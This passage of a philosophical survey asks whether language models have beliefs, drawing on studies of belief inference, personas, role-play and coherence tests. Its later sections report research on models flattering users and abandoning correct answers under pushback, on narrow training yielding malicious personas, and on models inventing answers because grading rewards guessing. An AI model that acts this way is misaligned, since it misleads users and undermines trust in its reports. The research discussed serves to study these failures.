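Each domain had 500 cases, and the model gave 16 separate responses to each case. Three were judgments of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four thresholds in three different ways. For example, a model might have to:

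- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
- decide whether to screen when missing a sick patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one;
- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Someone who maximizes expected value would switch from no to yes at 20% in all three versions. In the bet, for instance, the expected gain at 20% is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.

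Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. The probability the model states varies around z, and the probability $P_j$ that it answers yes to decision j follows the formula

$$\log\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\beta_j$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. The two numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply it switches there. With a threshold of 0.20 and a $\beta_j$ of 4, a model whose degree of belief is 0.25 answers yes about 76% of the time, and one whose degree of belief is 0.10 does so about 4% of the time.

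For each model, they fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5.

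The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores generally rose with overall capability. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves made almost no difference.

Smolin and Wilder ran a further test using only the 12 decisions with stated thresholds. They fitted the formula to two of the three framings and predicted responses to the third, did the same with the three domains, and then combined both tests. For the most capable models, the predictions almost always ranked cases correctly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, predictions were considerably less accurate for new framings and domains than for familiar ones.

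Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent questions. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another framing. The strongest models largely avoided this. Smolin and Wilder note that such differences are not necessarily irrational, since a model might be averse to risk.

A capable model's stated probability was a good measure of its inferred belief. For the best models, this answer alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. It is therefore reasonable to measure a capable model's credence by asking it for a probability. Smolin and Wilder did not compare this method with MAC.

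These results are good evidence that the strongest models have beliefs in the interpretationist's sense, at least about the kinds of question in the study, but they are not evidence that the models obey the axioms of probability. All 16 responses to a case concerned the same claim, so a model could do well even if its credences in "the patient has the disease" and "the patient does not have the disease" did not add up to 1. Dutch-book measurements, which use bets on related claims, test coherence more directly.

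Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A medical risk calculator that printed a score and compared it with a threshold would pass their test in its own domain, and few people think that calculators have beliefs. An interpretationist can reply that a calculator fails outside its domain, while the best models remained predictable across three very different domains. But every decision in the study was a single choice about one yes-or-no fact. The study also didn't compare pretrained models with fine-tuned versions of them, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning makes models more predictable in this way.

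### Whether models act on what they believe

Beliefs should also guide action over longer periods. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but think it is still open whether the models have stable enough tendencies to act. One worry is that a model only produces text. They reply that some models control robots, and that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires.

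They find some evidence of planning in economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An earlier study found that ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after playing the responder. Agents that write software are better evidence, because they break a goal into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that a file contains an error and wanting the program to work.

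Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. A user supplies the agent's goal, and each session usually starts without memory of previous ones. Pretraining, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions all influence what the agent does, and the resulting goals have no clear ranking. I think the first reason is weak, since an employee who follows a manager's instructions still has beliefs about how to carry them out. The lack of memory is a more serious problem, but only for the idea that a single believer persists across sessions.

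Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat. A small change to a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. They suggest two possible replies. Each session with a model may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things in different sessions because it doesn't always say what it believes.

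Appealing to a hidden goal is risky for an interpretationist. If every contradiction can count as an attempt to please someone, the hypothesis fits any behavior and predicts very little. It helps only if it predicts what the model will say, such as a changed answer when the user expresses a different opinion. The idea of separate agents raises the question of what has the beliefs.

### The weights, the conversation and the character

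A company may run one set of weights on thousands of computers, in millions of conversations at once. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. "Quasi" leaves open whether these are real mental states. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that philosophers eventually have to determine whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

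The main candidates for the believer are the following:

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The weights and the function they compute | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| The hardware | The computers that run the model | One conversation can move between computers, and one computer can handle many conversations |
| The virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | A service may switch to another model during the conversation |
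| The thread | A series of virtual instances that take over the same conversation | Different models may share no internal states |
| The character | A stable set of apparent beliefs, values and traits | Many characters are short-lived |

Chalmers favors the thread. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists the properties he looks for, including lasting through a conversation and having coherent apparent beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread. When a model writes, it stores information about earlier tokens that it uses to predict later ones. In one experiment, Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude started the line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If a different model took over halfway, it would have to reread the conversation and form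 its own plan, and it might choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation would have two minds in succession.

Smolin and Wilder found some evidence about how far conversations with the same model share beliefs. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning came before. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those that followed another, though usually less well than responses that shared the same reasoning. So the weights seem to give a model's conversations similar starting beliefs, which then change separately.

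What counts as a contradiction depends on whether the believer is the model or the virtual instance. Researchers often ask each question in a new conversation. Opposite answers in two conversations may express contradictory beliefs if the believer is the model, but they are more like a disagreement between two people with the same education if it is the virtual instance.

One reason to consider characters as possible believers is the *simulator view*, which holds that a pretrained model is a system that can produce many characters, such as a doctor, a Shakespearean villain or a conspiracy theorist, depending on the text it has to continue, rather than a single agent. According to Beckmann and Butlin, its early proponents include Murray Shanahan and colleagues, and the pseudonymous writer Janus. In 2022, Jacob Andreas made a related proposal that a model predicts text partly by representing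 the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written it. The simulator view may seem to leave no believer at all, because the model doesn't hold the views it simulates and the characters don't last long enough to hold beliefs.

Beckmann and Butlin think this underestimates some characters. They reserve the word *persona* for a stable set of tendencies that an observer can recognize again and interpret as a character's beliefs, values and traits. They propose that the believer could also be a persona within one conversation, or a persona that recurs across a model's conversations. They do not choose among these two candidates and the virtual instance.

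### Two characters who disagree

Suppose a model plays two characters. One is a Victorian physicist who is 90% confident that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. The other is a modern assistant who is 5% confident that it does. Each character is coherent, because the physicist gives 10% credence to the denial and the assistant gives it 95%. A single believer with all these credences would be badly incoherent, but if we attribute them to the characters, there are two coherent believers who disagree.

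A researcher who doesn't know which character will answer could still get coherent results. Suppose each character answers half the time, whatever the question, and says yes with a probability equal to its credence. The model then answers yes to "Does light travel through the aether?" with probability 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. It answers yes to the denial with probability 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. The two probabilities add up to 1, although 0.475 is neither character's credence.

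The results become incoherent when the wording changes which character answers. Suppose the question about the aether sounds old-fashioned and brings out the physicist 70% of the time, while the denial sounds modern and brings out the physicist only 20% of the time. The probabilities of "yes" are then

$$0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.645$$

$$0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.78$$

and they add up to 1.425. MAC would assign the model incoherent credences, although neither character has any.

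This defence is too easy if it applies to every contradiction. Anyone could remove Claude's contradiction about the two films by inventing one character for each order of the titles. Goldstein and Lederman's approach rules this out, because an interpreter should not divide a system more finely than successful prediction requires. A second character is worth positing only if it also predicts other behavior. The Victorian physicist, for example, should also be wrong about atoms and write in an old-fashioned style. Swapping two film titles brings no such changes, so positing a second character explains nothing about Claude's answers.

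Chalmers's approach has a related limitation. If we use coherence to help decide what counts as the believer, then any finding that the believer is mostly coherent is partly due to how we chose it. A fair test of coherence would first identify the believer in some other way, for example by fixing the model, the instructions and the conversation.

### Whether role-playing models believe what they say

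When a language model plays a character, the character might have beliefs of its own, or the model might be pretending. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B play ten historical people, such as Darwin, and five typical figures of an era. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. For instance, Darwin would have accepted that the aether transmits light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth.

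They trained or prompted the models to adopt a character in four ways: a description in the prompt, a set of biographical facts, supervised fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and Open Character Training. This last method uses preference optimization to train a model towards a written description of a character, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it express malicious views on unrelated subjects.

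Sturgeon and colleagues measured belief in three ways. First, they used linear probes to estimate how strongly a model's internal activity marked a statement as true, on a scale where the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Second, they presented a false claim as the model's own earlier statement, replied that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether the model defended it. Third, they asked the model questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows.

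| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable with the others because its claims were different and its shift is for statements that denied or excused historical atrocities.

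Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to play their characters convincingly. Llama gave answers that fitted its character's identity 98% of the time, but it rarely stood by the character's false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues report one exchange in which a model playing Darwin asserted that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, it replied, still as Darwin, that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. After the same kind of training, Llama defended true claims from the character's era 65% of the time, so it was not giving in to every challenge.

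An interpretationist should therefore hesitate to say that this Darwin believes in the aether. The belief would predict that he asserts the claim, but not that he quickly retreats from it or fails to use it in later reasoning. A better hypothesis is that a single believer, who knows modern physics, is playing a part. After Open Character Training, the model usually defends the claim and reasons from it, so the hypothesis that the character believes in the aether predicts its behavior much better.

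The evidence from inside the models is less clear. A statement's probe score predicted whether a model would defend it, but only weakly. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may detect how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Beckmann and Butlin also cite a 2026 study by Lampinen and colleagues in which the direction that marks claims as true or false changed with the persona. That result suggests a model's internal marks of truth can belong to the character it is playing. The two studies may have reached different conclusions because some ways of producing a character affect a model more deeply than others.

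### Whether fine-tuning matters because it makes one character stable

These findings suggest a different explanation for why fine-tuned models seem more like believers. According to the *persona selection model*, a theory that Beckmann and Butlin describe, pretraining teaches a model to play many characters because this helps it predict text by many authors. Fine-tuning then makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the rest. The others remain available, so a user can still get an assistant to play Darwin.

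Beckmann and Butlin report some support for this theory. Researchers had three fine-tuned models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity across roles. In all three, the activity differed most between roles like the usual assistant, such as a teacher or librarian, and roles such as a ghost or demon. Emergent misalignment also fits this theory, since training can more easily bring out a malicious character the model already knows than teach it bad views on each subject separately.

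If this is right, interpretationists can agree with Hofweber and colleagues that fine-tuning matters, but for a different reason. A pretrained model has no settled character, so its answers in different contexts may be too varied to express the beliefs of a single believer. Fine-tuning makes the answers more uniform, but this is a difference of degree. Given a long prompt that firmly established one character, a pretrained model might behave much like a fine-tuned assistant. An interpretationist should then say that this character has beliefs too, so pretrained models might produce many short-lived believers rather than none.

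The two explanations differ on training that makes a character stable without making it truthful. Open Character Training taught Llama to defend claims its developers knew to be false, such as the existence of the aether. Hofweber and colleagues' argument gives no reason to think this training made truth the standard for the model's states, but an interpretationist could say the resulting character sincerely believes those claims. A developer could also reward a model for true answers and still produce one whose answers changed with every rewording of the question. Hofweber and colleagues could say that this model's states ought to be true, while an interpretationist would find few beliefs in it.

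Researchers could test how much of fine-tuning's effect comes from stability by collecting Smolin and Wilder's 16 responses from a pretrained model, the same model with a prompt that establishes one character, and its fine-tuned version. If the prompt made the pretrained model nearly as predictable as the fine-tuned one, then by the interpretationist's standard, much of what fine-tuning adds would be a stable character.

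## Views on which rational norms bind no language model

Hofweber and colleagues and the interpretationists give different reasons for thinking that some language models might have beliefs, but other philosophers deny that any do. If they are right, coherence norms don't apply to language models, which are neither rational nor irrational. On a more modest position, coherence is a quality that a model's output should have, whether or not the model has beliefs. Similarly, a railway timetable that lists a train as arriving before it leaves is faulty but not irrational.

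### Whether a norm of belief could apply to a model

The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that language models, given their structure, cannot have beliefs or intentions if either of two theories of belief is correct. The first, which Hernandez Flowerman calls *mere constitutivism*, holds that there may be a norm of belief, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. The second, *normativism*, holds that the norm is stronger than that. Some philosophers hold a third view, that belief has no norm at all.

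Calling a map that puts Vienna in Portugal incorrect classifies the map but does not imply that anyone ought to redraw it. A mere constitutivist can likewise treat false beliefs as incorrect by definition without concluding anything about what the believer ought to do. A normativist thinks that such a conclusion does follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* describes a similar debate about whether meaning must be normative just because meaningful expressions have conditions under which they are correct.

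Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained for truth ought not to contradict itself, because a false belief is defective. That conclusion does not follow if "defective" only classifies a belief as incorrect, since the model could then hold two contradictory beliefs, one of them incorrect, without violating any norm that binds it. But this objection would apply equally to people.

Hernandez Flowerman and Hofweber and colleagues both link belief to a norm, but they disagree about whether anything can bring a model's states under that norm, and so reach opposite conclusions about fine-tuned models. Hofweber and colleagues think training can do this by giving the states the function of being true. Hernandez Flowerman thinks the structure of language models rules out belief. Fine-tuning normally changes a model's parameters but not its architecture, so it would not remove an obstacle in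 the architecture.

Which side is right depends partly on where the norm comes from. Hofweber and colleagues' account is closest to what Schnurr (2017) calls teleo-functionalism in *The Unruly Mind*, a version of normativism that ties the norm to a state's function. A stricter theorist could say that a believer must be able to recognize its own mistakes as mistakes, and that adjusting a model's parameters doesn't give it this ability. This seems too strict, because a dog can expect its dinner without considering whether the expectation is correct. To exclude language models, anyone who thinks dogs have beliefs needs a condition that dogs meet and the models do not.

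### A world to check beliefs against

One possible reason that rational norms bind no language model is that these models lack contact with the world. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "believes" tempt people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. People ordinarily apply the word to agents that act in the world with their bodies and so can check their beliefs against reality. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge can look, find none and stop believing it, but a bare language model that writes "there is milk in the fridge" has no way to look.

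Shanahan allows that talk of belief becomes more appropriate when a model is part of a larger system, especially one that uses tools, processes images or controls a robot. The argument is therefore weaker against current systems than against the bare models of 2022. A coding agent may write that a program will pass a test, run the test, get a failing result and change the program. The agent's environment is limited, but the test result does not depend on what anyone has written about the program.

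Shanahan's condition also classifies some models differently from Hofweber and colleagues' condition. According to Hofweber and colleagues, a chatbot fine-tuned for truth might have beliefs even if it has no tools or sensors. By Shanahan's condition, it is a poor candidate for having beliefs because it cannot check anything. The two accounts are closer on models with cameras, since Hofweber and colleagues also think that perception can make truth the standard for a model's states.

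In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) thinks, as Levinstein and Herrmann do, that it is often too quick to deny that models have beliefs because they "just" predict text. Shevlin draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. An account of a model's arithmetic does not show that the model has no beliefs, just as a complete account of the neurons in someone's brain would not show that the person has none. Shevlin counts belief and desire among the "shallow" concepts, which depend little on how a system works inside. If that is right, Hernandez Flowerman's appeal to structure succeeds only if the structure prevents a model from doing what believers do.

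*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a related argument that people's habit of attributing beliefs to language models is some reason to think the models have them, provided that belief is understood in an undemanding way. Further evidence could overturn that conclusion. Neither argument fully answers Shanahan's complaint that a bare model lacks something believers have. Shevlin also sets aside the question of what gives mental states their content, and accepts that readers with a demanding theory of content may find the case incomplete.

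### Whether a model's words mean anything

Two sentences can contradict each other only if they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's sentences mean nothing. They reason that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise by considering ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" means in her sentence, even though her listeners interpret it differently.

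Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intentions matter even for words that seem unambiguous in English, because sounds and marks have no meaning of their own. Conventions give them meaning, and the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. This challenges Grindrod's view that a model's words get their meaning from the public language, because something has to settle which public language the model is using.

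The argument would make some apparent contradictions disappear. Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, so he is tall for his age but short for a human being. If a model writes "Malik is tall" in one conversation and "Malik is not tall" in another, the sentences conflict only if they compare him with the same group. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that without intentions nothing settles which group the model means, unless it takes the comparison from the user's prompt. That exception matters for tests of coherence, where the model often answers only "yes" or "no" to a question whose meaning the experimenter's intentions can settle. The critic then has to rely on the more general claim that even the model's "yes" has no meaning.

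As an argument against belief, this has two weaknesses. First, the second premise denies that models have the attitudes needed for meaning, but someone who thinks fine-tuned models have beliefs will probably think they can have intentions too. Second, a creature can have beliefs without meaningful words, as many animals seem to. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, their argument mainly undermines the evidence about what models believe, because MAC and most tests of coherence use a model's answers to work out its beliefs, and meaningless answers could not express beliefs.

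### Models as stores of information

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output. Hofweber and colleagues explain how this could happen without the model knowing anything. They compare this to learning about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow.

Hase and colleagues discuss a view on which a language model is a kind of database. A database does not itself aim to hold only true or consistent information. People build and use it for their own purposes, so they are at fault if it contains a contradiction. On this view, when a model produces two inconsistent claims, its developers are at fault for building a model that does so.

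Hase and colleagues doubt that this fully describes models trained with RLHF. Such training selects to some extent for truthful and consistent output, and they think it gives a model a goal beyond storing what its developers supply. But nobody knows how far a fine-tuned model aims at truth and how far it just stores its pretraining data. To the extent that it just stores data, they say, we should not expect it to keep its beliefs coherent, and the developers are responsible for coherence instead.

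The database comparison also fits poorly when a model writes something new. Lederman and Mahowald consider *bibliotechnism*, the view that language models are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses. They defend it in part, but think it has difficulty accounting for names that a model introduces. Suppose a coding agent finds a fault that nobody had noticed and calls it "the Tuesday bug" in its report. The name seems to refer to that fault, although no person had used it that way. A defender of bibliotechnism could say the name refers to nothing until someone reads the report, but this is less plausible if other agents use the name to find and repair the fault before anyone does.

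### Coherence as a specification

A developer can require coherent output without settling whether the model has beliefs. In the satirical blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) imagines a speaker who uses language models' reported beliefs to study their decisions. An audience member objects that models may not have beliefs as people do. The speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. The speaker needs "beliefs" only as part of a mathematical description of how the models decide.

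Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes tests that use only a model's responses to invented problems, so the tester does not need to know the correct answers or collect human ratings. The tests rest on *representation theorems*, according to which behavior obeys certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, fits it. One test uses de Finetti's theorem to look for Dutch books against a model's stated probabilities, and the others use the model's choices.

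Suppose a model has $12 to spend on tea and coffee. When tea costs $1 a packet and coffee $2, it buys 2 packets of tea and 5 of coffee. When the prices are reversed, it buys 5 of tea and 2 of coffee. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $9 and had $3 left over. If more tea or coffee is always better, no stable preferences explain both choices. The rejected basket cost 75% of the budget each time, so the model scores 0.75 on a standard index of consistency, where 1 is the best score. The penalty is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

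Another test checks whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function could explain a model's choices under uncertainty. Suppose the model has $10 to spend on tickets. A rain ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and a dry ticket pays $1 if it does not.

| Price of rain ticket | Price of dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought | What would explain the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
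| $1 | $1 | 8 | 2 | Rain is at least as likely as dry weather |
| $1 | $2 | 2 | 4 | Dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain |

The explanations assume that an extra dollar is worth no more to someone who has more money, and that money is worth the same in either kind of weather. No probabilities fit both rows. Yet these choices would pass the shopping test, because the first set of tickets would have cost $12 at the second set of prices, more than the model could spend.

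A developer could report these penalties as a measure of quality or use them in training. Andrews recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. The tester therefore chooses whose consistency to measure and doesn't first have to discover who the believer is. A model is penalized if its answers change when the tester rewords a problem. A model that passes has met every requirement the chosen axioms place on the tested responses, but its responses to other problems may not meet them.

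A model that passed could still be inaccurate, just as a flat-earther with no contradictory beliefs would still be wrong. It could also have bad aims, since a financial adviser that always chose the investments with the highest commission could be as consistent as one that served its clients. Andrews warns that a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible probabilities and a terrible utility function, and therefore proposes the penalties as an addition to other kinds of training and evaluation.

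Developers also have to choose the axioms. Full expected utility theory rules out *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, which Andrews says some people might want in a system that faces real uncertainty. A developer who agreed could adopt weaker axioms, which is normal for a specification because its purpose is to produce a useful system. But if coherence norms follow from what belief is, as Hofweber and colleagues argue, a developer cannot remove them by wanting a different kind of system.

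### What difference a binding norm would make

Suppose a language model giving medical advice tells a patient that two drugs are safe together and a minute later says that they are not. The model is a faulty product if coherence is only a specification, and it may also be irrational if a coherence norm binds it. This makes little difference to blame, because irrationality is not a moral fault and the developers still chose to release the model. The database view is therefore right that the developers are responsible, but this doesn't show that the model has no beliefs, just as a teacher's responsibility for a pupil's confusion doesn't show that the pupil isn't confused.

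The difference matters more for explanation. Hofweber and colleagues point out that if an AI system's success did not come from states such as beliefs and desires, we would have to explain and predict its behavior very differently. If the assistant has beliefs, one of them may explain both what it told the patient and what it wrote in the medical record. But this explanation relies mainly on the belief itself rather than on a norm for beliefs. Someone can explain why a friend missed a train by saying that the friend had the wrong time in mind, without adding that beliefs ought to be true. The norm is necessary only on theories that make it part of what belief is.

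Knowing that a norm binds a system is not enough to predict its behavior, since people often violate norms that bind them. A hospital would learn more by measuring how often the assistant contradicts itself. The two views might still lead to different expectations about questions that training did not cover. A system that aims at truth might drop one of two contradictory claims on any subject once it considered both together, while a system trained only to meet a specification might be consistent only on the kinds of problem in its training.

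Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for forecasts that matched what later happened. The model's forecasts also became more consistent with one another, even though the training did not target consistency. Hofweber and colleagues' account fits this result, but so does a simpler explanation. If a model gives nearly 1 to a claim that turns out true and nearly 0 to its negation, the two numbers must add up to nearly 1, even if they are not credences and no norm binds the model.

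## Whether fine-tuning aims at truth

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish pretrained models from fine-tuned ones because they think fine-tuning can make truth part of what a model's states are for. Whether it does depends on what developers reward. Developers rarely reward truth alone, and some common rewards favor agreeing with the user or guessing confidently.

### The objective in RLHF

For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

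$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and π₀ is the model before RLHF. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the solution, although their β is the inverse of the one used here:

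$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

We multiply each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescale so the probabilities add to 1. Real training only approximates this.

Suppose a model gives a true answer with probability 0.3 and a false one with probability 0.7. The true answer earns one more unit of reward, and β is 0.5. The true answer's probability is then multiplied by e², or about 7.39, before rescaling, so it rises to

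$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7} \approx 0.76$$

If raters prefer the false answer by the same amount, the probability of the true answer falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 7.39), or about 0.05.

The penalty makes staying close to the earlier model part of the objective. If the true answer gets a reward of 1 and the false one gets 0, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 0.40 on the whole formula, while one that gives it 76% of the time scores about 0.54. So if the formula set the standard for the model's states, the better model would be the one that sometimes repeats a falsehood from its earlier training.

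Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that truth becomes part of the standard. They could also treat the penalty as a precaution. Reward models make mistakes, and a model that moves far from its earlier behavior is more likely to produce answers that exploit those mistakes. On this view, training can still aim at truth while the penalty limits how far the model moves.

### Rewards for agreeing with the user

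Raters sometimes prefer false answers. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs even when they are false. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in one of Anthropic's datasets were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. The paper also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. This problem could arise even if raters had no false beliefs, since someone can know an answer is wrong and still like its tone.

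Shapira and colleagues show that RLHF makes a model more sycophantic if $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher on average for answers that agree with the user's false belief than for answers that correct it. When β is large, this is nearly the same as comparing average rewards. When β is small, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and get a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user. Of these, nine in ten get 0, and one in ten is charming enough to get 4. Correcting the user gets a higher reward on average (1 against 0.4), and if β is 10, training makes correction slightly more common. But if β is 0.5, training raises agreement from 50% of answers to about 98%. A reward can therefore favor truth on average and still train a model to agree with falsehoods.

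The starting model also matters. If it gives the true answer with probability 0.99, a one-unit preference among raters for the false answer raises that answer's probability only from 1% to about 7% when β is 0.5. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement over correction, and that these differences in reward changed the models' behavior in every setup they tried.

### Which training stage makes models sycophantic

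Preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argued against it, how often it sided with the user's opinions on subjects such as politics, and how often it flattered people who asked for personal advice. The rates below are averages over the three models.

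| Behavior | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in flattery and siding with the user had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The answers developers collected for supervised fine-tuning may have taught the models to flatter.

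The last stage of training for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that a program can check. During that stage, the rate at which OLMo 3 sided with the user's opinion rose from 82% to 94%. Such training evidently doesn't necessarily make a model more independent on questions whose answers can't be checked this way.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that rates like these can combine two different behaviors. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 model versions from five lineages. In some prompts they added a claim such as "I think the answer is B", then measured how much the claim reduced the lead of the model's own answer over B.

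One answer's lead over another is the difference between their log probabilities. If a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.1, A leads by about 2.1, and a user's claim that reduces the lead by 1.5 doesn't change the model's answer. But if the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, A leads by only about 0.5, and the same reduction makes the model switch to B. A fine-tuned model may therefore change its answer less often just because it started with a larger lead, even if the user's claim influences it as much as before.

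All the pretrained models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. When the user responded to an answer with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every fine-tuned version dropped correct answers more often than its pretrained version, however large the correct answer's lead over the alternatives. When the objection named another answer, most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

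Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models dropped correct answers more often than fine-tuned ones, which seems to conflict with this. But their simulated users gave increasingly elaborate arguments, ending with citations. A pretrained model that gives weight to authority might keep its answer after a bare objection but drop it after a citation.

Believing a professor over an unreliable stranger is a sensible way to find out what is true, so such deference doesn't count against a model. Dropping a firmly held answer because someone objects is harder to defend, but the model might change what it says without changing what it believes. A courtier who agrees with everything the king says about the harvest can still have accurate beliefs about it, which he needs when the king asks an open question. Similarly, rewards for agreement might change a model's replies while rewards for true answers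 in other conversations keep its internal states accurate. So sycophancy is good evidence that fine-tuning does not aim only at true output, but weaker evidence about the function of the model's internal states. Because MAC uses only the model's answers, it could also lead us to attribute beliefs to a sycophantic model that it doesn't hold.

### Rewards for guessing

Some rewards depend on truth but still encourage a model to make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

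Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

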